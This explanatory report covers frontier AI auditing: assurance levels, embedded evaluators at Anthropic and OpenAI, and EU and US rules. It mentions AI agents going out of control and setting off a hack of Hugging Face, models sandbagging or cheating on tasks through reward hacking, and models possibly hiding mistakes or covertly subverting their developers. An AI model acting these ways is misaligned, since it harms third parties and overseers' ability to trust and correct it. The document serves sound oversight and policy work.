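A developer could keep the White House pledge by giving an auditor three weeks with one chatbot, or by opening its offices and computer records for years. The second audit would deserve far more trust, but a reader who knows only that "an independent auditor" was involved can't tell which kind took place. Brundage and colleagues propose a scale that would show the difference. They also want auditors to examine the whole company, because a developer may handle a model carelessly even if the model passes its tests.

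The proposal defines frontier AI auditing as using confidential information to check a developer's safety and security claims and to judge its systems and conduct against relevant standards. It covers companies whose models are no more than a year behind the best, and it mostly excludes models that anyone can download.

Some of the people behind the proposal could gain from it. Several authors work for evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research, which might carry out the audits. According to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026), the funders of Brundage's institute, AVERI, include the AI Underwriting Company, where two of the authors work. AVERI doesn't plan to become a large auditor. Brundage told Fortune that existing accounting and testing firms, or new startups, could take on that role.

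### How a correct test can mislead

An auditor who tests a company's main chatbot may correctly find that it reliably refuses to help with cyberattacks, but that finding can still give a false picture of the company. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for judging a whole company by only one part of it, and they describe four ways this can happen.

The company may have other models that the auditor never saw, such as a preview for business partners, a version with looser safeguards for one customer, or a research model that only staff use. The audited chatbot often behaves better than all of these.

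Even if the model stays the same, the system around it can change. For example, days after an auditor tests a chatbot, the company might give it web access and relax one of its filters.

Safe parts can also add up to something unsafe. A model that refuses to write malware may still write five innocent-looking fragments for five different accounts, which an attacker can then join together. Conversely, strong controls can keep the risk from a worrying model low.

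Finally, a company may guard its public service well but its internal network badly. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without any of the company's filters. Thieves have already stolen AI research from at least two frontier developers.

An auditor therefore has to examine models and systems, computing hardware, and governance together. Hardware records can reveal what no chatbot test would. For example, if a company declares three large training runs but its chips did enough work for four, the auditor should ask what the extra computing was for. Governance covers who can delay a release, how the company responds to incidents, and whether staff cut corners when a deadline is close. Examining it also helps the auditor decide how far to trust the company's documents, since a safety report is less credible if its writer's bonus depended on the launch date.

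These examples make a strong case against judging a company by one model. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* also argues that risk depends on how developers use and govern their models internally, though four of its eight authors also worked on the earlier paper. But auditors have much less practice assessing companies than assessing models. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues knew of no explicit outside assessment of a frontier developer's safety culture.

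### The four levels

An AI Assurance Level (AAL) describes how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve, not how safe the company is, so an auditor could conclude with great confidence that a company's safeguards are very poor.

**AAL-1, limited assurance,** covers one system. The auditor can query several versions of the model, read its reasoning, see the probabilities it gives to possible next words, and switch some safety filters on and off. (The paper calls this black-box access, although elsewhere it counts the reasoning and probabilities as grey-box.) The auditor also reads a few internal documents and interviews key staff, but has to take the company's word for most of what it says about training and internal practice. An AAL-1 audit can find dangerous abilities that show up in standard tests and obvious conflicts between a company's policies and its documents, but it can't detect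 deliberate concealment.

**AAL-2, moderate assurance,** covers one or more systems and the company's wider practices. The auditor gets grey-box access, samples of training and test logs, records of computing use, and the company's full safety case, its structured argument that a system is safe. Staff from several departments explain how the company actually makes decisions. The auditor reruns some of the company's tests and checks for sandbagging. These checks can reveal that a company was careless or published only its favourable results. The auditor still assumes that the samples are representative and that the company isn't actively lying, so a secret model or a long-running cover-up could go undetected.

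AAL-2 auditors also check that the model they tested is the one the public uses. In a Lawfare interview, Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) discussed the "Volkswagen problem", named after the carmaker whose diesel cars polluted less when their software detected an emissions test. An AI company could give its auditor a safer model than it gives its customers. The auditor can check for a substitution by comparing statistical patterns in the two models' outputs.

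**AAL-3, high assurance,** covers everything the company does unless there is a reason to exclude something. The lead auditor stays for years, has white-box access to every model, and reviews training runs and releases as they happen. Continuous records of computing use should reveal any large undisclosed training run. The auditor can detect most concealment but has to trust that the monitoring equipment works and that at least one of the auditors involved is honest and competent. A company that tampered with the equipment or conspired with others might still avoid detection.

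**AAL-4, very high assurance,** assumes that the company will cheat whenever it can. Several independent teams make surprise inspections, interview staff at short notice, and take apart samples of hardware to look for tampering. They aim to find even fairly small hidden training runs. Brundage and colleagues envision using this level to check, for example, an agreement between the United States and China, where neither side would accept the other's word. A new way of cheating, or an unknown flaw in a trusted encryption method, could still defeat the auditors.

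The authors also gave rough estimates of time, cost and readiness in January 2026:

| Level | Time needed | Cost | Ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks to a few months | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already |
| AAL-2 | Months at least | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3 | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

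They stress that the costs are very uncertain. Several million dollars a year looks low for AAL-4, which involves multiple teams and hardware tests. The last two dates also depended on large investments beginning soon.

### What is possible now

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and consider it best practice at the time of writing. They cite METR's review of Anthropic's report on the risk that its models might sabotage people's work as one of the first examples. METR read the unredacted report, so it could tell the public whether the redactions were reasonable. Three of the paper's authors work at METR, but the review fits the description of AAL-1 because METR reviewed limited internal evidence about particular models.

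AAL-2 is the authors' near-term goal for the leading developers, which could be defined as companies that have, in the past year, produced a system within three months of the state of the art. To reach AAL-2, the field needed more standardised methods and better ways to protect trade secrets. AAL-2 also calls for accredited auditors, but the authors were still proposing that somebody set up an accreditation scheme. An audit could therefore match AAL-2 in its access and methods but fall short because its auditors were not accredited.

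The upper levels are much harder because the auditor has to show that nothing important is missing. An engineer can carry a model's weights out of a data centre on a USB stick, and somebody can switch off a safeguard in seconds. To detect such acts, auditors could offer rewards to whistleblowers and account for how the company used its chips.

Secrecy is another obstacle, because the records that would expose cheating may also contain what a competitor or foreign spy most wants to steal. Zero-knowledge proofs are a partial answer. They let a company prove a statement about private data without revealing the data, but they still need too much computation for practical use at scale. Anthropic and UK AISI have tried a different method, in which secure hardware protects both the model and the evaluator's tests, but only on small systems that weren't in commercial use.

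AAL-3 and AAL-4 also depend on constant monitoring, since a conclusion can become false overnight. Embedded auditors are a simple option, but they aren't enough on their own for an audit to reach AAL-3.

### One claim at two levels

To check a developer's claim that it protects its model weights from theft, an auditor needs to know where all the copies are, who can reach them, and whether the company would notice if someone took one. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) lists access controls, logging, secure computing and weight protection among the things internal auditors might examine.

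At AAL-1, the auditor might have three weeks and API access to the model. Querying the model won't reveal whether its weights are stored securely, so the auditor has to rely on documents and interviews. The company might provide its security policy, an organisation chart, and a signed statement that only 60 engineers can access the weights. The auditor can spot that the policy relies on a security committee missing from the chart, but probably won't find out that 200 former contractors still have working passwords. The auditor could fairly conclude that the company says it restricts access and that its documents are consistent with this.

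At AAL-2, the auditor has months and can bring in security specialists. They might compare the policy with a sample of 100 access requests and find that 12 had no approval. Engineers might mention in interviews that they share an account when a training run fails at night. The specialists could run a penetration test, in which they attack the company's network with its permission, and perhaps reach the weights through a forgotten backup server. If the attack failed, the auditor could report that result and state that, apart from the 12 requests, the company followed its rules in the systems sampled.

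This is much better evidence, but it doesn't prove that the weights are safe. There could be a copy on a system outside the sample, or an employee could have taken one home. Brundage and colleagues warn that a failed test attack is weaker evidence than a successful one, because a foreign intelligence service may have far more skill and time than the testers. The claim therefore needs to specify the kind of thief it covers.

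### Findings that expire

The AAL-2 conclusion about the weights would become doubtful as soon as the company copied them to a new data centre. Brundage and colleagues therefore want every finding to list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, the safety settings and how the company offers the model to users. When one of these changes significantly, the finding should lapse or go back to the auditor for review. AEF-1's checklist, by contrast, describes an evaluation that has already ended.

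Auditors might review governance and safety culture once or twice a year. Each new training run, release or serious incident would trigger its own review, and automated tools would monitor the model's public behaviour continuously.

The hard part is deciding which changes should cancel a finding. If every small update did, companies would need new audits constantly. If only a new model did, a finding could still stand after the company removed an important filter. The authors acknowledge that there is no agreed threshold. Some tools can detect a change in a model's weights from its outputs, but little research has examined whether outsiders can reliably notice a change to the system prompt or the safety filters.

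Whole-company scope, assurance levels and continuous monitoring are three of the paper's eight design principles. The other five are:

- **Scope of risks:** Audits should cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, information security, and social harms such as emotional dependence on chatbots. The authors compared this list with 300 recent AI incidents, and it covered all those that involved frontier AI and serious harm. They leave out slower changes to society, such as people losing skills because they rely on AI.
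- **Access:** Auditors should see enough to reach a sound conclusion, under strict security. For instance, only part of the team might read the most sensitive files, at the company's offices.
- **Independent experts:** Lead auditors should own no shares in the company they audit, and people should wait before moving between auditors and developers. The authors also want payment models that make auditors less dependent on their clients.
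- **Rigour:** Auditors should choose their own measures, record them before they see the results, and be free to widen the audit when something worrying turns up. Another auditor should be able to repeat the work.
- **Clarity:** Each report should state its scope, assurance level, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations. The board gets the full report, and the public gets a version that the auditor confirms is fair.

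### The comparison with financial audit

Much of this approach comes from accounting. Companies have long let outside accountants read confidential records and tell investors whether the published accounts are reliable. Brundage and colleagues compare a system card to a financial statement, because the company writes it and an outsider can check it. They compare AI safeguards to internal controls, the procedures a company uses to prevent errors and fraud. A rule that two engineers must approve any copying of model weights is similar to a rule that two managers must approve a large payment.

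Accountants also distinguish between limited assurance and the stronger "reasonable" assurance, which roughly correspond to AAL-1 and AAL-2. By some professions' standards, AAL-1 wouldn't count as an audit. Another rule worth borrowing is that an auditor should draw an unfavourable conclusion if a client refuses access without a good reason. An AI developer that wouldn't show its incident reports could then expect the auditor to count this against it in the public report.

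Financial audits, however, have a poor record of catching deliberate fraud. The public thinks a clean audit rules out fraud, while auditors promise much less, and this "expectations gap" has persisted. The same could easily happen with AI. A company might advertise that it "passed an AAL-2 audit", and few customers would know that AAL-2 auditors assume the company isn't deceiving them.

In *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, Scholl draws a warning from the 2008 financial crash. Before the crash, government-certified rating agencies gave their highest grade to packages of loans that turned out to be far riskier than the grade implied. The agencies had little reason to be stricter, because the penalties came years later and never threatened their survival. An AAL would not prevent the same failure in AI audits. A careless auditor could still claim a high level,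 so somebody has to check that the auditor did the work.

The comparison with financial auditing is weakest where the criteria are unsettled. An accountant checking a company's profits can use detailed rules about when a sale counts as income, but no equivalent rule exists for deciding whether a model's safeguards against bioweapons are adequate. If an expert needs 40 hours to get around the safeguards, two auditors with the same evidence could disagree, one calling them strong and the other unacceptable, and more access and time wouldn't settle the disagreement.

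According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), Illinois will require large frontier developers to have an annual independent audit from 2028 at the earliest, and the auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". In *Show Your Work*, the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights welcomes the law but says that AI auditors still need to bring their methods up to that standard. It suggests that a state agency publish guidance on what an adequate audit involves. NetChoice, a trade association for internet companies, objected more harshly to a bill requiring such audits, saying that there was no defined methodology and no standards for what the audits should assess. NetChoice has an interest in avoiding the mandate, but it largely agrees with the law's supporters that standards are missing. Jefferson Public Radio reported in October 2026 that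 California has asked a group of experts whether the state should set standards for an adequate AI audit.

Brundage and colleagues accept that no sufficiently detailed and widely accepted criteria exist. They argue that auditors can start with existing standards, including the company's own policies, the law and good industry practice, and ask experts to fill the gaps. An auditor can already check whether a company ran every test its policy requires before a release. To stop companies from passing audits by promising very little, they want auditors to judge each company against good practice as well as its own promises. They would keep the aims of auditing stable, let the methods change as AI changes, and have an oversight body inspect the auditors' work.

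This is a good answer for factual claims, because waiting for perfect criteria would leave false statements unchecked, and experience from early audits should help people write better criteria. It is less convincing when the company's policy is too weak. Existing laws mostly require developers to have a safety policy but set few requirements for how strict it must be, and "good practice" can mean whatever the leading companies do. Since the AAL measures only confidence, an AAL-4 audit could establish almost beyond doubt that a company had followed a weak policy. An audit report should therefore display the standard it used as prominently as its assurance level.

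## Placing evaluators inside the company

An auditor aiming for AAL-2 needs logs, internal documents and frank conversations with staff. When the auditor works from outside the company, the developer usually chooses which of these to provide. In a 2025 review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk, METR relied on internal documents that Anthropic passed on, written answers to its questions, and interviews with key employees. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each participating company shared its most capable internal models and a wide range of non-public information, then approved what METR could disclose. Even with this access, METR could ask only about things it already knew of or could guess at.

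In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's models went out of control and set off a hack of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Researchers from the AI safety nonprofits METR and Redwood Research planned to spend two days at OpenAI investigating. According to *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, a Reuters story in The Indian Express, they noticed gaps in the data, and the work stretched to six days over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit. If they had stopped after the planned two days, they would have written their report from incomplete records.

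An embedded evaluator has more time to notice such gaps and can investigate them without waiting to be invited back. If the evaluator finds a test in a log that nobody has described, they can look it up and ask the person who wrote it. Staff can also volunteer information that the evaluator wouldn't have thought to ask for. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR in the story carried by Boise State Public Radio that employees "help you find your blind spots".

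Embedding also lets evaluators watch a model while the developer is still training it or using it internally. METR has argued since January 2025 that a model can be dangerous before its public release, so a test just before launch can come too late. Evaluators can also use training records to explain behaviour that they could only observe in the finished model. For instance, if a model cheats on programming tasks, an evaluator with access to earlier versions can find out when the cheating began and what the developer was rewarding at the time.

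Two three-week stays at AI companies have each uncovered vulnerabilities that were new to the company. In March 2026, METR reported that one of its staff had tested part of Anthropic's internal system for monitoring AI agents. In October, it published a similar test at OpenAI, which a METR employee carried out with a colleague from Redwood.

The companies mainly worry that embedded evaluators will carry secrets to a rival. Reuters reported that the companies discussed having employees observe the evaluators at work, and barring anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. For the public, the risk is that evaluators who spend months beside a company's staff will come to like them and share their assumptions, which would make it harder to write a damning report.

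### The comparison with bank examiners

Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners regulators place inside the largest banks. A big bank understands its own risks better than any outside observer, so the examiners work on site, where they can spot dangerous risk-taking before it harms the public. Anthropic concedes that the comparison is imperfect, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*.

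One problem is that there may be too few evaluators. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, points out that large banks get teams of examiners, with rotating staff and decades of established process. He doubts that METR's six people at Anthropic can keep up with the internal reviews, training records and incident reports they are now allowed to read while also designing their own tests.

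The Hugging Face investigation supports Krell's point. According to Mother Jones, the investigators had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, and Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. Giving evaluators more access without more staff may only leave them with more unread documents, though METR can afford to hire, having raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026.

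The larger difference is legal. Bank examiners work for a regulator, so a bank can't choose them, send them away or refuse them its records, and the regulator can order the bank to change its conduct. METR is at Anthropic because Anthropic invited it, and it can't order the company to do anything. But METR can tell the public what it finds, while bank examiners' reports normally stay confidential. Because an embedded evaluator has to rely on publicity instead of legal power, the terms on which it can publish matter at least as much as its access inside the company.

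### What METR asked for

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on AI companies to advance their models more slowly, and made embedded evaluators the first step. He said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged the same day that OpenAI would also give outside evaluators "employee-like access", and OpenAI said soon afterwards that assessors should have "editorial independence".

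Two people familiar with the private negotiations told Reuters that, as late as 5 October, both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish. One of them said that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed by 8 October. Anthropic said this description didn't fit all its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking the right to approve the full text of reports.

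On 14 October, in the middle of these talks, METR publicly proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Private interviews conflict with having employees watch the evaluators. An engineer who thinks a launch was rushed is much less likely to say so with a manager's representative in the room. Late publication can also make a finding useless, since the company may have replaced the model by then.

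METR's October proposal for alignment assessments goes much further. These assessments examine whether a developer's models act against its intentions. METR wants to survey misaligned behaviour broadly to establish the worst that a developer's agents could plausibly do. It also asked to analyse companies' internal incidents, using Hugging Face as its example. It had begun to work out the details in a July note on the access outsiders might need after such an incident and how they should share their findings.

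Ideally, METR wants evaluators who run experiments on unreleased models to have the same access to code and computing infrastructure as an employee who studies similar questions. Mother Jones reports that this includes the training code and the company's simulation tools. Evaluators need this access because some questions require an experiment. If METR suspected that a particular reward had taught a model to hide its mistakes, it could use the training code to train one small model with that reward and another without it, then compare them. Without the code, it could only question the finished model and guess at the cause.

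METR's standard, the access a comparable employee has, is more useful than a promise of "deep" or "sufficient" access because the developer knows exactly what its own researchers can open. It also avoids the main difficulty with giving evaluators the minimum necessary information, which is predicting which files will matter. But a developer that withholds important records from its own safety researchers could also withhold them from evaluators and still claim to meet the standard.

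### Anthropic's terms

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR the day after METR published its requests. Six METR employees have company computers, office space and internal tools comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Anthropic's staff can share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk.

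The three exceptions are customer data, material covered by lawyer-client privilege, and details of the models' architecture. The exception for customer data is the easiest to justify, since customers never agreed to share it with METR. The exception for privilege could exclude more than it appears to, because lawyers often direct a company's internal investigation after a serious incident, which may put some of the most revealing documents off limits.

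Anthropic withholds the architecture because METR also works with other companies and could leak it. METR can answer many questions without it. But an evaluator who relies on reading a model's chain of thought would want to know whether the design lets the model do more of its reasoning without writing it down. Anthropic says it will generally try to share such details, after internal approval, when there is a good enough reason.

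METR can publish its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic can't veto them and can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance. METR may tell the public whether it thinks the redactions were justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what they cover. In return, the six METR evaluators have signed binding agreements and work separately from the rest of METR, so even METR researchers on other projects with Anthropic can't see their work.

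These terms are much better than METR's terms for GPT-5.6 Sol, which gave OpenAI the legal right to block any conclusion that depended on non-public information. But they may not yet cover all of METR's work at Anthropic. METR's review of Anthropic's section on automated research came out on 5 November, three weeks after the announcement, and Anthropic still had the right to redact any non-public information from it.

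Only METR has this position so far. Anthropic sorts its evaluators into three tiers:

| Tier | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| First | Enough for a narrow investigation, as Anthropic decides | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Second | More information | No approval needed; Anthropic can require redactions, which the evaluator can challenge publicly |
| Third | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the second tier |

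SecureBio is in the first tier. It has published a pilot review of an earlier Anthropic risk report and is now reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August 2026 report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after that review. Anthropic starts new partners on tighter terms to find out whether they can keep secrets and have the skills and resources for the work.

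A trial period makes sense for access, because a leak can't be undone, but it is harder to defend for publication. Anthropic itself says that evaluators of frontier models need expertise, independence, sufficient access and freedom to publish. A first-tier evaluator lacks the freedom to publish. Anthropic could give SecureBio the second tier's publication terms and still protect its secrets by applying the same predefined redactions and keeping SecureBio's access narrow.

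Anthropic is also working with the consultancy Accenture and its AI business, Faculty, on attacking safeguards and testing alignment. It named Faculty as its first embedded evaluator in September, before the two had agreed on what Faculty could see or how it would report. Anthropic pays Accenture directly for the first phase, although its own requirements include financial independence. It thinks a government or a dedicated fund should eventually pay for such work.

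### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro reports that, depending on the project, the assessors can use intermediate versions of models (checkpoints), source code, training and test data, monitoring systems and technical documents, and can talk to the staff responsible. The protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also cover a secure on-site workplace, dispute resolution, conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods.

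**Apollo Research** will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against their developer, and they will test four claims:

- Training did not give the models an incentive for such subversion.
- Strong tests do not bring it out.
- The models have not attempted it during internal use.
- The reasoning behind it would be detectable.

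To check these claims, Apollo can read code and datasets, query checkpoints, and study records from reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards. The records include the model's rewards and, where available, its reasoning. Apollo will publish two reports, each listing the questions Apollo couldn't assess.

METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that OpenAI's own tests may have missed. METR sets its own priorities and designs its own experiments within that run. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that this work is narrower than the broad survey METR had proposed. METR and OpenAI have also agreed in principle on a wider test of OpenAI's monitoring, but haven't settled its scope.

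Transluce has six weeks on site to review the tests that OpenAI uses to check its models' alignment after their main training. Transluce wants to know how well these tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. It can't publicly share its results on models that OpenAI uses only internally, as thezvi points out. OpenAI and Transluce plan about eight more weeks of work in early 2027, when Transluce would also learn how test results affect decisions to release a model.

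Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model's network. Its researchers will monitor training runs, find the causes of unwanted behaviour and help to correct them. Goodfire will publish some of its findings, but the work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers. It may well make the models safer, but it is closer to what the Frontier Model Forum calls supplementation than to an independent check. A company that helps to fix a training run also can't easily judge the result impartially.

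Under Apollo's published terms, OpenAI limits what the assessors can learn and report. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo can talk to, though Apollo can suggest names. The assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches them. OpenAI may also withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. It has promised not to hide data merely because doing so would spare it embarrassment, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

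Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it, which the agreement calls attestation, or Apollo can establish the same fact independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that the team skipped a planned safety test to meet a deadline. Apollo could ask OpenAI to attest to this, or check the records for the test. If OpenAI declined and the records were unclear, Apollo couldn't publish the engineer's account, but it could report that OpenAI had declined and explain how this limited its conclusions.

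Employees misremember things or pass on rumours, and a company should have a chance to correct mistakes before they appear in a public report. Attestation provides that chance, but it puts the employee at risk. Because the list of approved contacts is short, OpenAI could often work out who had talked as soon as Apollo asked it to confirm a statement. METR's proposal for private interviews would let evaluators hear the statement without this risk, although they would still need some way to verify it.

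OpenAI can also ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence behind a conclusion. Apollo may tell readers how the redactions affect its findings and readers' ability to judge them. A reader might therefore learn that Apollo rejected one of the four claims but not see the evidence behind the rejection.

### The dispute over employee-like access

Critics quickly compared these terms with Altman's pledge. Von Arx told NPR that the assessors had very narrow scopes, that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, added that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the assessors' teams.

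Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed made the same complaint. One of them, Mikita Balesni, described watching outside auditors bargain with OpenAI over small improvements in access, weeks after Altman had publicly promised them much more. Another, Tomek Korbak, who had been the technical contact for outside evaluators during the Hugging Face investigation, called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company now wanted to drop quietly.

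The three dismissed employees knew the earlier investigation well and may have a grudge, but the published terms support them on the main point. According to thezvi, OpenAI's ostensible reason for firing them was that they had shared information inappropriately in an outside safety collaboration. Whether or not that was fair, their dismissal may also make employees on the approved list more careful about what they tell Apollo during the new assessments.

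OpenAI responded by pointing to the lack of standards for such work. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the approved list and have a process for getting formal statements about what they hear informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on frontier assurances, said the company was opening some of its most sensitive tools and models, chosen for their importance to key safety claims.

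OpenAI has a reasonable case for narrow questions, since six people who spend four months on four claims may learn more than six people who can investigate anything at the company. But narrow questions don't require narrow access. Apollo could stick to its four claims and still read the messages in which staff discussed them, or talk to any engineer who had worked on the relevant training run. OpenAI can cite leaks as a reason to refuse, but its point about missing standards doesn't explain why it gave evaluators less access than Anthropic did. The AI Evaluator Forum had published its conditions in September, more than 200 researchers had signed them, and METR's team at Anthropic had much wider access a month before OpenAI's announcement.

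The agreements are still worth having. Even thezvi, who says they don't meet Altman's pledge, welcomes the choice of credible partners and accepts that OpenAI has plausibly met its much less demanding commitment under the White House accord. OpenAI calls this a first phase, and the planned second phase with Transluce would bring broader access.

### How close each comes to AAL-2

Working inside a company doesn't by itself bring an evaluator up to AAL-2, and the announced terms put the two companies in different positions:

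| Feature of AAL-2 | METR at Anthropic | The four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Scope includes the company's wider practices | Yes: risks, incidents and practices | No: each has an assigned subject |
| Access beyond inputs and outputs | Yes, but not to architecture details | Yes, for selected models |
| Training and test records | Broadly what risk staff can see | Those relevant to the agreed subject |
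| Records of computing use | Not among the excluded categories | Not among the resources OpenAI lists |
| Conversations across departments | Staff may share information freely, with three exceptions | Mostly limited to approved staff |

Anthropic's terms give METR most of what an AAL-2 audit needs. To reach that level, METR would still have to rerun some of Anthropic's tests, check for sandbagging, compare the model it tested with the one customers use, and look beyond alignment to subjects such as information security. Six people would struggle to do all of this well, and METR has little reason to claim expertise in every part of it.

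OpenAI's assessors go deeper than AAL-1 on their own subjects. Apollo, for example, has access to checkpoints and training rewards. But the four projects together are not an AAL-2 audit. All four concern how models behave and how OpenAI tests or monitors them. None covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety policies, and thezvi considers checking this the main job of an embedded evaluator. Transluce's six weeks are also short for an AAL-2 audit, which takes months at least.

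Without accredited auditors, neither arrangement could formally qualify as AAL-2. Both are also voluntary, so Anthropic could move METR down a tier, and OpenAI could decide not to begin a second phase.

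## Conditions set by law and government

Companies that voluntarily allow outside evaluations have the most reason to withdraw access just after an evaluator finds something serious, and other companies may never invite evaluators at all. Only a state can order a developer to open its systems and punish it for refusing. Public rules can also help more careful companies, because a developer that leaves four weeks for outside testing is at less of a disadvantage if its rivals have to do the same.

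A common objection to government rules is that they age quickly and that governments have too few people who understand the technology. The experts who led the drafting of the EU's safety rules for advanced models made both complaints in a July 2025 statement, which appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online edition of those rules. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The drafters had 5 to 15 companies in mind, but they warned that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years. They also wanted the safety unit of the European AI Office to grow to 100 staff, and complained that nobody there was assigned to follow developments at the frontier.

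The first complaint is a good reason not to write particular tests or thresholds into law. It is a weaker objection to requiring that evaluators get enough time, because that rule should still make sense in ten years. The shortage of staff is harder to fix, but the drafters pointed out that UK AISI had hired experts from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind by paying more and recruiting faster than governments usually do.

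So far, only some of the public arrangements carry a penalty:

| Arrangement | Who must comply | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, including the Commission's own evaluations | Providers of general-purpose models in the EU, with extra duties for those that pose systemic risk | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's frontier AI law | Large frontier developers | Up to $1 million per violation |
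| American and British testing agreements | Nobody has to sign | None in law |
| American government review before release | Nobody | None |
| White House accord | Six companies, by their own promise | None |

### The EU Code of Practice

The AI Act requires companies to test models that pose systemic risk, but it leaves most of the details open. The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to comply. Companies don't have to sign it, but those that decline, as Meta did in 2025, must still meet the Act's requirements by other means.

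According to Technology's Legal Edge, a law blog, the final Code makes independent external evaluation mandatory, despite earlier talk of dropping it. The requirement applies only to companies that sign the Code, and it has two exceptions.

A signatory has to arrange outside evaluation for each systemic risk it identifies. Four risks are always on the list: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks; loss of human control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. The developer can skip outside evaluation for a particular risk if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier reference model. To show this, it has to meet three conditions:

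- It foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause the harm.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference model on light tests of general ability and of abilities relevant to the risk, apart from small increases that don't materially raise the risk.
- It knows of no other difference that could materially raise the risk.

A developer might release a smaller, cheaper version of its main model that is worse at biology but better at hacking. The developer can then skip the outside evaluation for biology but still needs one for cyberattacks.

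This is a sensible way to save evaluators' time, and a model that clearly advances the frontier shouldn't qualify. But the developer runs the comparison itself, and its reference model may never have had an outside evaluation. Any model on the market before the Code's publication can serve as the reference if the developer knows enough about it and has no reason to think its risks unacceptable. Small increases could also add up if a developer compares each new model only with the previous one. The AI Office can look for this because the developer has to justify the comparison in the Model Report it gives the office when it releases a model.

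The other exemption applies when a developer looks for qualified evaluators and fails to appoint any. The developer must start the search early, for instance with a public call open for 20 business days, and promptly notify the evaluators it identifies. If it still finds nobody, it can go ahead, but it must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. The think tank interface had argued for a very similar exemption, with a four-week search, because evaluators are scarce and a default requirement would encourage new ones to enter the market. It also wanted the AI Office to accredit evaluators. The Code has no accreditation scheme, so the developer chooses the evaluator and explains its choice to the AI Office.

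Evaluators should get "adequate" access, information, time and other resources. Depending on the test, access can include the model's internal activity, raw output probabilities and chain of thought, and the version with the fewest safeguards. A developer that already has a helpful-only model may have to share it, but doesn't have to make one. The information can include the system prompt, relevant training data and earlier test results. The developer should also provide enough computing power to repeat runs, and engineering help to find bugs and refusals that artificially lower scores.

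Much of this list applies only "as appropriate", which the Code defines as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk. For example, an evaluator studying whether a model hides its intentions has a strong claim to see its internal activity, while one testing whether it can write persuasive propaganda may not. If the developer and evaluator disagree, the developer decides at first, but it must describe the access it gave in its Model Report. Alternatively, it can have the evaluators describe their access directly to the AI Office, which would be a better check because developers and evaluators may remember the access differently.

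The Code gives at least 20 business days as an example of an appropriate period for most risks and methods. This includes designing or adapting the test, fixing it, running it and analysing the results. Brundage and colleagues found that evaluators often get only days. A developer can allow fewer than 20 business days, but it would need a good explanation for giving a team five days to run a new kind of test.

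Under the Code, an independent evaluator must not depend on the developer financially, operationally or through its management, and must reach its conclusions free from the developer's control. It also needs expertise in the risk, experience testing models and proper information security, and it must agree to protect any trade secrets it sees. The Code doesn't specify how much money creates financial dependence. METR should easily qualify because it takes no payment for its evaluations, but a small firm that earns most of its income from one developer should not. An evaluator that charges several developers a fixed fee probably qualifies, though the AI Office could reasonably take a stricter view.

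The Code is weaker on publication. Developers must give the AI Office any available reports from outside evaluators, as far as confidentiality agreements allow and in a way that leaves the evaluators in control of publishing their findings. But the clauses on testing before release don't limit what those agreements can contain, so a developer could still insist on a veto like the one OpenAI had over METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol.

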